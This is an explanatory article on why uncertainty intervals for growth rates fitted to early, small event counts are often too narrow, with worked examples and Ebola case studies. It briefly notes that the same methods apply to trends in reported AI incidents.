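# Random noise in early growth-rate estimates, from epidemics to reported AI incidents

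## What does a growth rate fitted to early counts claim to know?

When a new disease appears, epidemiologists count the cases reported each day or week and use those counts to estimate how fast the outbreak is growing. This estimate, called the growth rate, is used to forecast how many people will fall ill and to decide how hard to respond. Health authorities need it most in the first weeks, when there are few cases and chance has a large effect on each count. A published growth rate therefore usually comes with an interval, a range of values meant to show how far chance could have moved the estimate. If the interval is too narrow, readers can mistake chance variation in the early counts for a property of the disease.

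The same statistics apply to any short series of counts, including counts of AI incidents, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. To judge a growth figure for these incidents, a reader has to know what its uncertainty interval accounts for.

### Growth rate and doubling time

A count grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every unit of time. If μ(t) is the expected count in week t, then

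μ(t) = μ(0) · e^(rt)

and r is the growth rate, the proportional increase in the expected count per unit of time. "Expected" means the average over all the ways chance could have played out; the count that anyone actually sees scatters around it. Because the growth compounds continuously, an r of 0.34 a week means about 40% more events each week, not 34%. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, as Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2018), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, set out, so an r of 0.34 a week doubles the count about every two weeks.

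The UK government's *The R number in the UK* explains both the growth rate and the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The reproduction number makes sense only where cases cause further cases, but a growth rate can describe any rising count, whatever the cause.

### Two ways to fit the trend

The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, r. One of the simplest ways to measure r is therefore to fit an ordinary linear regression to the logarithms of the counts, as Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022) note in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*. For example, the invented weekly counts 4, 6, 7, 11, 15 and 22 give a slope of 0.33 a week.

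The regression cannot handle a week without events, because zero has no logarithm. A common workaround is to add a constant such as 1 to every count. *Multiple Contrast Tests for Count Data* (2025) describes this as a pragmatic compromise, but other statisticians criticise it. Here, adding 1 to each of the six counts lowers the slope from 0.33 to 0.30. The regression also gives a count of 4 the same weight as a count of 22, although random variation is proportionally much larger in the smaller count. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) lists the unstated assumptions of least squares: all points have equal weight, errors are independent and symmetrical, and the order of the observations does not matter.

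Poisson regression fits an exponential curve to the weekly counts without taking their logarithms. The analyst assumes that each week's count comes from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events fall in a week when they happen independently of one another, and that the mean of this distribution lies on the curve. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, and a count with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. The analyst then looks for the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. There is no closed formula for this curve, so a computer has to search for it.

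The two methods estimate slightly different things. In *Revisiting advice on the analysis of count data*, Morrissey and Ruxton (2020) traced the log-transform method's apparent failure in earlier simulations mainly to researchers estimating the mean of the transformed counts but comparing it with the logarithm of the mean count. Since the growth rate concerns the expected count, Poisson regression matches the definition more closely.

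Both are deterministic trend fits. The analyst assumes that the underlying process follows a smooth curve exactly and that all the scatter comes from independent errors around it. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that such a fit treats every gap between curve and data as measurement error.

### Where the interval comes from

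The width of the interval depends on how sharply the probability of the data falls away when one tilts the curve from its best position. For Poisson regression the answer is short. Reuter and Schwabe (2024), in *Poisson Regression in one Covariate on Massive Data*, give the matrix that measures this and its inverse. Write M0 for the sum of the fitted counts, M1 for the sum of each fitted count times its week number, and M2 for the same sum with the week number squared. The entry of the inverse that belongs to the slope is then the variance of the estimated growth rate:

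variance of r = M0 / (M0 · M2 − M1²) = 1 / (N · V)

N is the total count, and V = M2/M0 − (M1/M0)² is the variance of time with each week weighted by its count. The standard error of the growth rate is 1/√(N·V). It shrinks with more events, and also with a longer stretch of time, because counts spread over more weeks determine the slope more precisely.

In a long exponential series, most events lie near the end, V approaches 1/r², and the standard error approaches r/√N. With 100 events, the standard error is therefore about 10% of the growth rate, and halving it takes four times as many events. This approximation understates the standard error for short series. The expected count has to grow about 150-fold before the approximation comes within a tenth of the full formula.

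The six counts show the whole calculation. Number the weeks 0 to 5.

- The total N is 65. Multiplying each count by its week number and adding gives 223, so the average event falls at week 223/65 = 3.43.
- The best Poisson curve is the one exponential curve with the same total and the same average time. Trial and error gives r = 0.341 a week and fitted counts of 3.9, 5.5, 7.7, 10.9, 15.3 and 21.6.
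- With those fitted counts as weights, the average of the squared week number is 14.15. Subtracting 3.43² leaves V = 2.38.
- The standard error is 1/√(65 × 2.38) = 0.080. (The shortcut r/√N would give 0.042, about half.)
- A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.184 to 0.499 a week.

The doubling time therefore lies between 1.4 and 3.8 weeks, with a best estimate of 2.0. That range is already wide. From 22 events a week, ten more weeks of growth would lead to about 140 a week at the slowest rate and about 3,200 at the fastest.

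Real outbreaks give similar numbers. Lumpy skin disease, a viral disease of cattle, reached Sardinia in June 2025. *Transmission Dynamics and Control of the 2025 Lumpy Skin Disease Epidemic* (Loi, Muroni and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Poisson regression to the first four weeks, in which farm outbreaks rose from 4 to 14 a week. It found a growth rate of 0.366 a week, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.684, and a doubling time of 1.9 weeks, with a range from about 1 to 14. Even this interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it takes the choice of weeks as given. An automatic rule selected those four weeks because counts rose in them, up to the peak, and a period chosen for its growth will tend to show growth.

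### Three kinds of noise

The arithmetic is correct if each week's count is independent of the others, the variance of each count equals its mean, and the expected count follows the exponential curve. Epidemics tend to violate all three conditions. People who fall ill this week caught the disease from people who were already ill, so a high count tends to lead to another. Growth also slows as fewer people remain susceptible. Ma fitted exponential curves to longer and longer stretches of a simulated epidemic, and the estimated rate eventually fell as the stretch got longer. He concluded that there is no reliable method for choosing where to stop.

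How much damage a broken assumption does depends on where the randomness comes from.

Observation noise is the random difference between what happened and what someone counted. For example, a doorman counting visitors with a clicker misses a few and counts others twice. His mistakes on Friday don't affect how many people come on Saturday. A deterministic trend fit allows for errors of this kind.

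Demographic noise arises when a small number of individual events each cause a random number of further events. Suppose ten people hear a new joke. Some tell nobody, some tell one friend, and one tells a whole office. If the first few hearers happen to be talkative, more people are telling the joke the following week, and every later week builds on that larger number. Epidemiologists also call this process noise, which Taylor and colleagues describe as the chance sequence in which individuals become infected, infect others, and recover or die. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025) compares it to independent coin flips that decide each individual's fate.

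Shared shocks raise or lower the chance of many events at once, as when rain on a Saturday empties every café terrace in town. Ecologists call this environmental stochasticity. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, explains that fluctuations in the environment can threaten even large populations, whereas accidents of individual birth and death matter most in small ones. With n independent events, the relative scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it fades as numbers grow. Rain cuts the takings of a hundred terraces by the same proportion as the takings of one, so a larger count gives no protection against shared shocks.

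### Overdispersion and coverage

Neither N nor V measures how far the counts scatter around the curve, so a much more erratic series can give exactly the same Poisson interval. The counts 3, 10, 2, 16, 9 and 25 also total 65 and have the same average time as the first series, so the fitted curve and its standard error are identical.

| Weekly counts | Poisson regression, r and 95% interval | Line through logged counts, r and 95% interval | Dispersion ratio |
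|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7, 11, 15, 22 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.38) | 0.03 |
| 3, 10, 2, 16, 9, 25 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) | 0.35 (−0.18 to 0.88) | 3.4 |

The last column is the variance of the counts around the fitted trend divided by their mean. It is estimated by squaring each gap between count and fitted value, dividing by the fitted value, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of weeks minus two. For independent events the ratio is 1 on average. The second series has a ratio well above 1, which means it is overdispersed, with more scatter than independent events would give. The first series has less scatter than independent events would normally give, so the line fitted to its logarithms has an interval far too narrow for 65 events. The width of that interval depends entirely on the measured scatter, and six points are too few to measure scatter well.

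*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring overdispersion makes the standard error too small by a factor equal to the square root of the dispersion ratio. For the erratic series, that factor is about 1.85. Statisticians have corrections for this, but readers can't tell from a printed interval whether anyone applied one.

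Researchers usually test an interval by its coverage, which is how often intervals built by the same method contain the true value. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. The true growth rate of a real outbreak is unknown, so researchers simulate many outbreaks with a rate they set and count how many of the intervals contain it. In simulations by Němcová and colleagues, which estimated the reproduction number, 90% Poisson intervals contained the true value 82% of the time when the dispersion ratio was 1.5 and 50% of the time when it was 6. Their formula predicts both figures. For a 95% interval and a ratio of 4, it gives a coverage of 67%.

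Fitting the curve to running totals makes matters worse. Each total includes all the earlier counts and their errors, so the errors are no longer independent, and the totals look smooth even when the weekly counts are erratic. King and colleagues fitted deterministic epidemic models to running totals from simulated outbreaks and found that the 99% confidence intervals contained the true reproduction number only about 25% of the time. Running totals can also distort the estimate. The totals of the first series are 4, 10, 17, 28, 43 and 65, and a line through their logarithms has a slope of 0.54 instead of 0.33. The slope is too steep because the totals start from zero in the first week and so grow too quickly at first.

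Demographic noise is harder to detect. Early luck shifts the whole path of an outbreak up or down, and the later counts may then follow a smooth curve with the wrong slope. The dispersion ratio stays low because there is little scatter around the curve. Ma simulated 400 epidemics with identical parameters and fitted each with two curves that start exponentially and then level off. The true growth rate fell within the intervals from the simpler, logistic curve 43% of the time and within those from the more flexible Richards curve 65% of the time. Ma attributes the shortfall to treating process noise as observation noise. The difference between the two curves suggests that the choice of curve also contributes. If the six counts from 4 to 22 came from a chain of infections, their interval of 0.18 to 0.50 would have to be wider, but a reader couldn't tell this from the counts alone.

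For reported AI incidents, whether an interval of this kind contains the true growth rate as often as it should depends on whether incidents cause further incidents, as infections do. It also depends on how much of the rise and the scatter comes from shared shocks and from changes in what people report.

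## How does chance in who infects whom change the growth rate one sees?

The weekly counts 4, 6, 7, 11, 15 and 22 gave a growth rate of 0.34 a week, with a Poisson interval of 0.18 to 0.50. To work out how much wider that interval should be for a chain of infections, we need a model of how single infections add up to an outbreak. The simplest such model is a branching process, in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases.

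### From single infections to a growing outbreak

An outbreak has n infectious people. Each infects others at an average rate b, say 1.5 people a week, and stops being infectious, through recovery, isolation or death, at a rate d. Mathematicians call the infections births, and the ends of infectious periods deaths or removals. *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, by Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, defines a birth-and-death process as one in which the number of cases moves up or down by one at a time. If d is 1 a week, the average infectious period is one week, and each case infects b/d = 1.5 people on average. This ratio is the reproduction number, R.

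The model keeps b and d constant, which is reasonable only while almost everyone is still susceptible. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* describes this phase as having hundreds or at most thousands of infections, still a small fraction of the community.

With Z active cases, bZ infections and dZ removals occur per unit of time on average. The expected number of cases therefore grows at the rate r = b − d:

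mean at time t = n · e^(rt)

This is the same exponential curve that a deterministic trend fit uses. The scatter around it has two sources. Every infection or removal is a chance step of one case, and there are (b + d)Z such steps per unit of time. Any lead or deficit that has already built up also grows along with the outbreak. The variance therefore increases at a rate of 2r times itself, plus (b + d) times the mean. Solving that equation leads to the formula that Davison, Hautphenne and Kraus (2018), in *Parameter estimation for discretely-observed linear birth-and-death processes*, give:

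variance at time t = n · ((b + d)/(b − d)) · e^(rt) · (e^(rt) − 1)

If an outbreak starts with ten cases, and b = 1.5 and d = 1 a week, then r is 0.5. After four weeks the mean is 74 cases and the standard deviation is 49, whereas a Poisson count with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 8.6. The scatter depends on more than the growth rate. With b = 0.5 and no removals, r is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 22 because the same net growth comes from fewer random events.

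### Early luck sets the level of the curve

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative scatter:

relative scatter = √( (1/n) · ((R + 1)/(R − 1)) · (1 − e^(−rt)) )

The standard deviation of the case count, as a percentage of the mean, rises at first and then levels off. With R = 1.5, it approaches 71% for an outbreak that starts with ten cases and 7% for one that starts with a thousand. Half of the final relative variance (the square of this ratio) builds up in the first doubling time, three quarters by the second and seven eighths by the third. By then the outbreak is large enough for later luck to average out. An outbreak that has pulled ahead stays ahead by roughly the same proportion, so on a logarithmic scale the curves of lucky and unlucky outbreaks become roughly parallel.

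Chance in who infects whom can have a very large effect when an outbreak starts from one person. In a process without removals, where every case goes on infecting others indefinitely, the number of cases divided by its mean settles at a random value, which has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Dascaliuc, Michalowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Delayed Yule Process*, credit David Kendall with showing this in 1966. One outbreak in ten ends up below 0.105 times the mean and one in ten above 2.3 times the mean. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 22, or about four and a half doublings, although the infection rate is the same.

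A permanent change in level does not have to disturb the slope, however. In the same work Kendall found that once the value of this early luck is given, the births follow a Poisson process. Kortchemski (2013), in *A predator-prey SIR type dynamics on large complete graphs*, states the result exactly. If W is the early luck, the number of births up to time t has a Poisson distribution with mean

W · (e^(bt) − 1)

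so births arrive at the rate W·b·e^(bt). That is an exponential curve with independent events around it, which is just what Poisson regression assumes. W affects only the height of the curve. An analyst who lets the fit choose the starting level therefore absorbs the early luck into that level, and the interval for the slope is right. The same holds for several initial cases, because independent Poisson processes add up to another Poisson process.

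Even when cases cause one another, the Poisson interval is not necessarily too narrow. It does become too narrow if the analyst forces the fitted curve through the known number of first cases. If chance has raised the overall level of cases, the fit can then account for it only by making the slope steeper.

### Removals make the interval too narrow

Kendall's result no longer applies when patients recover, as real patients do. A chance run of early recoveries does not show up in that week's new infections, but it leaves fewer people to cause infections in every later week. This makes the slope less certain than the Poisson formula implies.

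The birth-and-death model gives a lower limit for the error. Suppose someone observes every infection and removal and knows the removal rate d exactly, so that only b is unknown. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (Hautphenne and Horton, 2025) sets out the classical estimator of b, which divides the number of infections by the total time that all cases spent infectious. With B infections, its relative error is about 1/√B, so its standard error is about b/√B. Subtracting the known d adds no error, so r has the same standard error.

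In a long series, the Poisson interval instead rests on a standard error of r/√B. The ratio of the two is

b/r = b/(b − d) = R/(R − 1)

The nominal interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of at least 2 when R is 2, and at least 3 when R is 1.5, because r is a small difference between two larger rates. With b = 3 and d = 2 per week, 100 infections determine b to within 0.3, or 10%. But r is only 1 per week, so the same error is 30% of the growth rate.

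An ordinary Poisson curve fit does not reach this limit because it uses only the infection times, not the number of active cases. In a long series, the fitted growth rate is the number of infections divided by the sum of the times from each infection to the end of the series. Summing the effects of every chance infection and removal on this ratio gives a standard error of (b + d)/√B, so the fit's nominal interval is too narrow by a factor of (R + 1)/(R − 1).

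| R | Smallest possible factor, R/(R − 1) | Factor for an ordinary Poisson fit | How often its nominal 95% interval contains the true rate | Infections needed for a 10% standard error, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 67% | 225 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 49% | 400 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 900 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 11 | 14% | 3,600 |

The Poisson formula gives 100 as the number of infections needed in every row. The growth rate is hardest to estimate in slowly growing outbreaks, because nearly as many cases end as begin.

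Two checks support these factors. When d is zero, both factors equal 1, in agreement with Kendall. Davison and colleagues prove a formula for the error of a growth rate estimated from counts of active cases at regular intervals, with the removal rate unknown. When the counts are very frequent, the formula reduces to √(b(b + d)/B). At R = 2 this is 2.4 times the nominal error, between the 2 and the 3 in the table. It should fall between them, because frequent counts give more information than the times of infections alone but don't give the exact removal rate.

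Simulations also agree with the b/√B rule. In *Estimation of rates in population-age-dependent processes by means of test functions*, Fan, Hamza and colleagues (2025) simulated populations with a birth rate of 0.4 and a death rate of 0.2 over one unit of time. A population that starts with 100 individuals should have about 44 births, for which the rule gives a standard error of 0.060 for the birth rate. Their 100 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.059. For populations that start with 1,000 individuals, the rule gives 0.019 and the simulations gave 0.020. Their method estimates the death rate from individuals' ages instead of taking it as known, so the match need not be exact.

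The derivation assumes that a person becomes infectious at once, that the rates never change, and that the length of the infectious period varies widely, with an exponential distribution. Real diseases do not meet these assumptions. If every infectious period had the same known length, the smallest possible factor at R = 2 would be 1.7 instead of 2. Large differences between people in how many others they infect increase the factor. The factors also apply only to long series. In a short series, the Poisson interval is already wide because the fit must estimate both the starting level and the slope from the same few weeks.

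### The six weekly counts as a chain of infections

To see what happens in a short series, suppose that each week is one generation. The 4 cases of the first week infect the 6 of the second, those 6 infect the 7 of the third, and so on. The usual estimate of R, known as the Harris estimator, divides all the cases that have a parent in the series by all the cases that could have been parents:

R = (6 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 22) / (4 + 6 + 7 + 11 + 15) = 61/43 = 1.42

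Davison and colleagues note that this is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The growth rate is its logarithm, 0.35 a week, almost the same as the 0.34 from Poisson regression.

The error depends on how much the number of people infected varies from case to case. The simplest assumption is that everyone is equally infectious, so that the number of people each case infects has a Poisson distribution with variance R. The theorem of Davison and colleagues then gives a standard error of 1/√61 = 0.13 for the growth rate, compared with 0.08 from the independent-events formula. The 95% interval for the growth rate widens to 0.10–0.60 a week, and the range of doubling times widens from 1.4–3.8 weeks to 1.2–7.0 weeks.

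Because the series is short, the widening is a factor of 1.6, well below R/(R − 1) = 3.4. The long-series shortcut r/√N gave a standard error of 0.042, about a third of 0.13.

### When a few cases cause most infections

People are usually not equally infectious. Some meet many others while they are ill, or shed more virus, and a single crowded event can produce dozens of infections. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and often describe it with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean of R and a variance of

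R + R²/k

The smaller k is, the more unequal cases are in how many people they infect. As k becomes very large, the distribution approaches a Poisson distribution. The birth-and-death model corresponds to k = 1, because people with longer infectious periods infect more others.

With R = 1.42 and k = 0.5, half of all cases infect nobody. About a fifth infect three or more people and cause 72% of all infections. If everyone were equally infectious, the cases that infect three or more people would cause 41%.

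Putting the negative binomial variance into the same theorem gives a simple formula for the six-week example:

standard error of r = √( (1/R + 1/k) / 43 )

The 43 is the number of potential parents. The table applies this formula to the same six counts under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the six counts | Cases that infect nobody | Growth rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
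| Independent events (Poisson regression) | – | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Chain, everyone equally infectious | 24% | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Chain, k = 1 | 41% | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.74 |
| Chain, k = 0.5 | 51% | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.14 to 0.84 |

In the last two rows, the interval includes zero, so a disease with no underlying growth could have produced this more than fivefold rise if one or two early cases happened to infect many people.

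The Poisson curve is still a reasonable way to estimate the slope. Under the chain assumptions, its estimates would have a standard error of about 0.13 if everyone is equally infectious and 0.26 if k is 0.5, barely more than the Harris estimator's. But its nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 76% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second.

The value of k has to come from outside the series, typically from contact tracing, in which investigators record who infected whom. Estimating the variance from the five jumps between successive counts would give a relative error of about 63%, according to Davison and colleagues' formula. The estimate would also be misleading here because the six invented counts are unusually smooth. A chain of equally infectious cases would produce counts this smooth only about one time in fifty, and a chain with superspreading would do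 so even less often.

The intervals in the last rows are also rougher than they look, because they are based on normally distributed errors and superspreading makes the errors lopsided. With 43 potential parents and k = 0.5, the growth rate one sees depends heavily on how many people a handful of them infect.

### Only the outbreaks that survived

Early growth-rate estimates are biased upwards because nobody fits a growth curve to an outbreak that died out after three cases. Without this selection, chance would be as likely to make growth look too fast as too slow.

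In the birth-and-death model, an outbreak that starts from one person eventually dies out with probability d/b, or 1/R. At R = 1.5, that happens to two outbreaks in three. The ones that remain are those whose first cases infected more people than average, or stayed infectious for longer. From the extinction formula in Novozhilov and colleagues' review, one can work out the average size of the outbreaks that still have active cases at time t:

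mean among survivors = (R · e^(rt) − 1)/(R − 1)

For R = 1.5, the surviving outbreaks average 4 cases after one doubling time, then 10, 22 and 46 after two, three and four. The average over all outbreaks, including those that have died out, is 2, 4, 8 and 16. The survivors seem to grow fourfold in the first doubling time, then by factors of 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1 in the next three. Someone who watched only the survivors would see fast growth that gradually slowed, even though b and d stayed the same.

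Rebuli, Bean and Ross (2018), in *Estimating the basic reproductive number during the early stages*, correct for this by fitting a model of outbreaks that are certain to become established. They multiply the rate of each infection or removal by the outbreak's chance of reaching a set number of cases after that event, divided by its chance before the event. Requiring the outbreak to exceed 50 cases lowered the estimated reproduction number by about 0.2 on average. For a disease with a reproduction number near 1.5, that would be a large part of the excess over 1 that drives growth.

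The same correction in the birth-and-death model shows that the bias is concentrated in the period when few cases are active. Suppose R = 1.5 and the outbreak never dies out. While there is one active case, infections occur two thirds faster than the true rate, and that person cannot recover before infecting someone. With ten active cases, infections occur only 0.6% faster. An analyst can therefore avoid most of this bias by leaving out the first few cases, though this shortens the series.

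Early estimates also tend to be too high for reasons other than survival. Mercer, Glass and Becker (2011), in *Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak*, also point to imported cases that analysts wrongly count as local transmission, and to outbreaks that begin in groups where the disease spreads more easily than in the general population. Unlike the survival effect, these two biases don't depend on having few cases, so a larger count does not automatically remove them.

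Selection can even hide a decline. Hautphenne and Horton studied how the classical estimators behave when a process with R below 1, which is certain to die out, happens to survive for a long time. In the simplest version, each birth adds one individual, and the estimated birth and death rates both approach 2bd/(b + d), where b and d are the true rates. The ratio of the estimates therefore approaches 1, whatever the true R. With b = 0.5 and d = 1, for example, both estimates approach 0.67, and a population headed for extinction appears stable. They also constructed estimators that approach the true values even among survivors.

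Early estimates from an individual outbreak can still be too low. *Correlation of viral loads in disease transmission could affect early estimates* describes a simulated outbreak in which the estimated reproduction number was 1.96 on day 26, 3.68 on day 38 and 4.02 on day 50. An estimate made between days 30 and 40 could be misleading despite considerable confidence in it. An upward bias on average therefore doesn't justify lowering every early estimate.

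### When the effect fades

Demographic noise shrinks as counts grow, and so does the bias from survival. An outbreak with R = 1.5 has a 1.7% chance of dying out when it has ten active cases and a 0.03% chance when it has twenty. Both the noise and the bias depend on the count at the start of the fitted period. In simulated Ebola outbreaks, Taylor and colleagues found that fitted growth times varied more when the fit began with fewer cases.

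As infections accumulate, the true standard error and the reported one both fall in proportion to 1/√B, so the ratio between them stays the same. At R = 2, an ordinary Poisson fit understates its error threefold after both 400 and 10,000 infections. The true standard error is 15% of the growth rate with 400 infections and 3% with 10,000. For most decisions, 3% is negligible compared with changes in behaviour or testing.

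All this leaves out shared shocks, which larger counts do not average out. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (Hamilton and Walker, 2025) uses census data from 228 Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon to measure how the scatter in growth rates changes with population size. If births and deaths were independent, the scatter would be ten times smaller in a population a hundred times larger. Across 1,353 periods of growth, it was only about 3.3 times smaller. Hamilton and Walker attribute this to correlated fates, since members of a group share food sources, land, epidemics and failed harvests. Census errors that grow in proportion to the population would have a similar effect, so the data do not establish the cause.

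## How far too narrow were the intervals published for real epidemics?

Researchers could compare several published intervals for the Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013. In early September 2014, *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) put the reproduction number in Guinea at 1.51, with a 95% interval from 1.50 to 1.52.

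The data ended on 20 August, when Guinea had reported 607 cases, too few for such precision. In the birth-and-death model, the relative error in R is at least 1/√B, or 4% for 607 infections. The narrowest possible interval would therefore run from 1.39 to 1.63, about twelve times as wide as the published one. There were probably more infections than reported cases, but even if there were five times as many, and Althaus had known about all of them, the interval could not have been narrower than 1.46 to 1.56.

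### How running totals multiply the data

Althaus used a deterministic SEIR model, which moves people through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed. He fitted it to the running totals of cases and deaths published by the World Health Organization (WHO), treating each total as an independent draw from its own Poisson distribution.

But the 49 cases that Guinea had reported by 22 March 2014 are counted again in each of the 52 later totals. The 53 totals add up to about 16,500, so the calculation treats 607 cases as if they were 16,500 separate ones. This alone would narrow an interval about fivefold.

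Successive totals therefore share nearly all their errors. If cases enter the totals independently of one another, the correlation between two totals is the square root of the smaller divided by the larger. Guinea's totals were 579 on 18 August and 607 on 20 August, which gives a correlation of 0.98, so the second total adds almost no information about how far the epidemic had deviated from the curve.

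King and colleagues simulated outbreaks with a known reproduction number (R) of 1.4. Each started with ten infected people in a population the size of Guinea's and lasted 39 weeks, and each case had a 20% chance of being reported. They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise, and fitted a deterministic SEIR model to both the weekly counts and the running totals. They set the incubation and infectious periods to their true values and estimated only R, the reporting rate and the amount of measurement noise.

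Fits to running totals and to weekly counts both gave values of R that were about right on average. But the nominal 99% intervals from the running totals contained the true R only 25% of the time. Running totals look smooth, so the fit to them also badly underestimated the measurement noise, whereas the fit to weekly counts recovered it.

King and colleagues then fitted the Ebola counts in WHO's report of 1 October 2014. To separate the effect of running totals from the effect of ignoring chance in transmission, they fitted a deterministic and a stochastic SEIR model to each kind of data. The stochastic version lets chance decide each infection and recovery. These are their 95% intervals for R:

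| Data and model | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts, stochastic | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Weekly counts, deterministic | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Running totals, stochastic | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Running totals, deterministic | 1.2 to 1.24 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.25 to 1.31 |

For Liberia, fitting to running totals instead of weekly counts reduces the width of the interval from 0.5 to 0.2. Using a stochastic rather than a deterministic model makes no visible difference, probably in part because the outbreak was already large. Liberia reported more than 200 cases a week from mid-August, which means over a thousand infections a week at the 20% reporting rate that King and colleagues assumed. At that size, demographic noise largely averages out. The deterministic fit to weekly counts also estimated the measurement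 noise from the data, so it could count some of the randomness in transmission as measurement noise.

Even the stochastic intervals may be too narrow. When King and colleagues simulated outbreaks from the fitted model, the simulated counts varied more from week to week than the real counts from Guinea and Liberia. They took this as a warning against treating those outbreaks as simple SEIR epidemics. The model assumes that everyone in a country mixes with everyone else, but cases came from shifting local hotspots.

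### Ten thousand outbreaks with the same parameters

Taylor and colleagues simulated 10,000 outbreaks without reporting error to see how much the growth rate varies through chance in transmission alone. Each outbreak started from one infectious person. They chose parameters to imitate Ebola, with an average of 11 days from infection to infectiousness, six infectious days, a 70% chance of death, and four days between death and burial, during which the body can still infect others.

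Taylor and colleagues measured growth by the growth time, 1/r, in which the expected count rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The true growth time was 21 days, a doubling time of 14.6 days. About 58% of the outbreaks reached 50 cases. For each of these, they fitted an exponential curve to 42 days of running totals, starting on the day the outbreak reached 50 cases. The median fitted growth time was 20.7 days, but the middle 95% of the values ran from 17.0 to 30.1 days.

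In a real epidemic, an analyst sees only one such outbreak. Over another 12 weeks, cases would multiply by 140 with a growth time of 17.0 days, by 16 with one of 30.1 days, and by 55 at the true rate.

These simulations can also show how much of the overconfidence comes from running totals and how much from demographic noise. At the true rate, 50 cases become 369 in 42 days, so 319 are new. The Poisson formula, 1/√(N·V), gives the standard error that an analyst would report, and the spread of the simulated growth rates gives the actual one. (For daily new cases, Taylor and colleagues found fitted growth times from 16.6 to 28.5 days.)

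| Data fitted | Events the formula counts | Reported standard error of r | Actual standard error of r | Interval too narrow by a factor of | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily new cases | 319 | 11% | 13% | 1.3 | 88% |
| Running totals | 6,700 | 2.3% | 14% | 5.9 | 26% |

These approximations treat the errors as normally distributed and every outbreak as average in size. As in the Ebola fits by King and colleagues, running totals are the main reason the intervals are too narrow. Demographic noise widens the interval by a factor of only 1.3 here because the fit starts at 50 cases and covers just two growth times, so the Poisson interval is already wide. It would matter more in a long series, where the birth-and-death model gives a factor of about 3 for an outbreak with R near 2.

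### Keeping every value that could have produced the observed slope

Taylor and colleagues turned their simulations into a method for building intervals:

1. Choose a candidate value of R and simulate 10,000 outbreaks with it.
2. Fit each simulated outbreak in exactly the same way as the real one, with the same starting count and the same length of time.
3. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of the fitted growth times.
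4. Keep the candidate if the growth time fitted to the real outbreak lies in that range, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat for other candidates. The values that remain form the interval.

If the model is correct, 95% of outbreaks with the true R have a fitted growth time within the middle 95% of simulated ones, so the procedure keeps the true value 95% of the time. Running totals do little harm because the interval doesn't depend on how closely the curve fits the data, and because the totals distort the real and simulated slopes in the same way.

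For example, if the observed growth time is 20 days, candidate true growth times from 16.6 to 27.9 days could plausibly have produced it. Taylor and colleagues convert this range into reproduction numbers from 1.80 to 2.45, with a best estimate of 2.10.

The method can account only for the kinds of randomness that the analyst has built into the simulated model, and the Ebola simulations contained no reporting error. Taylor and colleagues therefore describe their intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

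### The Ebola estimates side by side

For the real epidemic, Taylor and colleagues used each country's running totals from the first 50 or so cases to 7 September 2014. They also quote estimates from the WHO Ebola Response Team, whose model included transmission before and after death. The table adds King and colleagues' stochastic fits to weekly counts.

| Country | Althaus | WHO team | Taylor and colleagues | King and colleagues |
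|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.51 (1.50 to 1.52) | 1.71 (1.44 to 2.01) | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.42) | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.3) |
| Liberia | 1.59 (1.57 to 1.60) | 1.83 (1.72 to 1.94) | 2.06 (1.93 to 2.27) | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) |
| Sierra Leone | 2.53 (2.41 to 2.67) | 2.02 (1.79 to 2.26) | 1.71 (1.40 to 1.82) | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.4) |

The intervals from Taylor and colleagues are 19 times as wide as those from Althaus for Guinea, 11 times for Liberia and 1.6 times for Sierra Leone. These ratios reflect more than demographic noise, because Taylor and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty about the time between infections. They did this by letting the share of transmission from dead bodies vary between 10% and 40%. But in their formula this changes R by only about 5% at a growth time of 21 days, so it explains a small part of the width.

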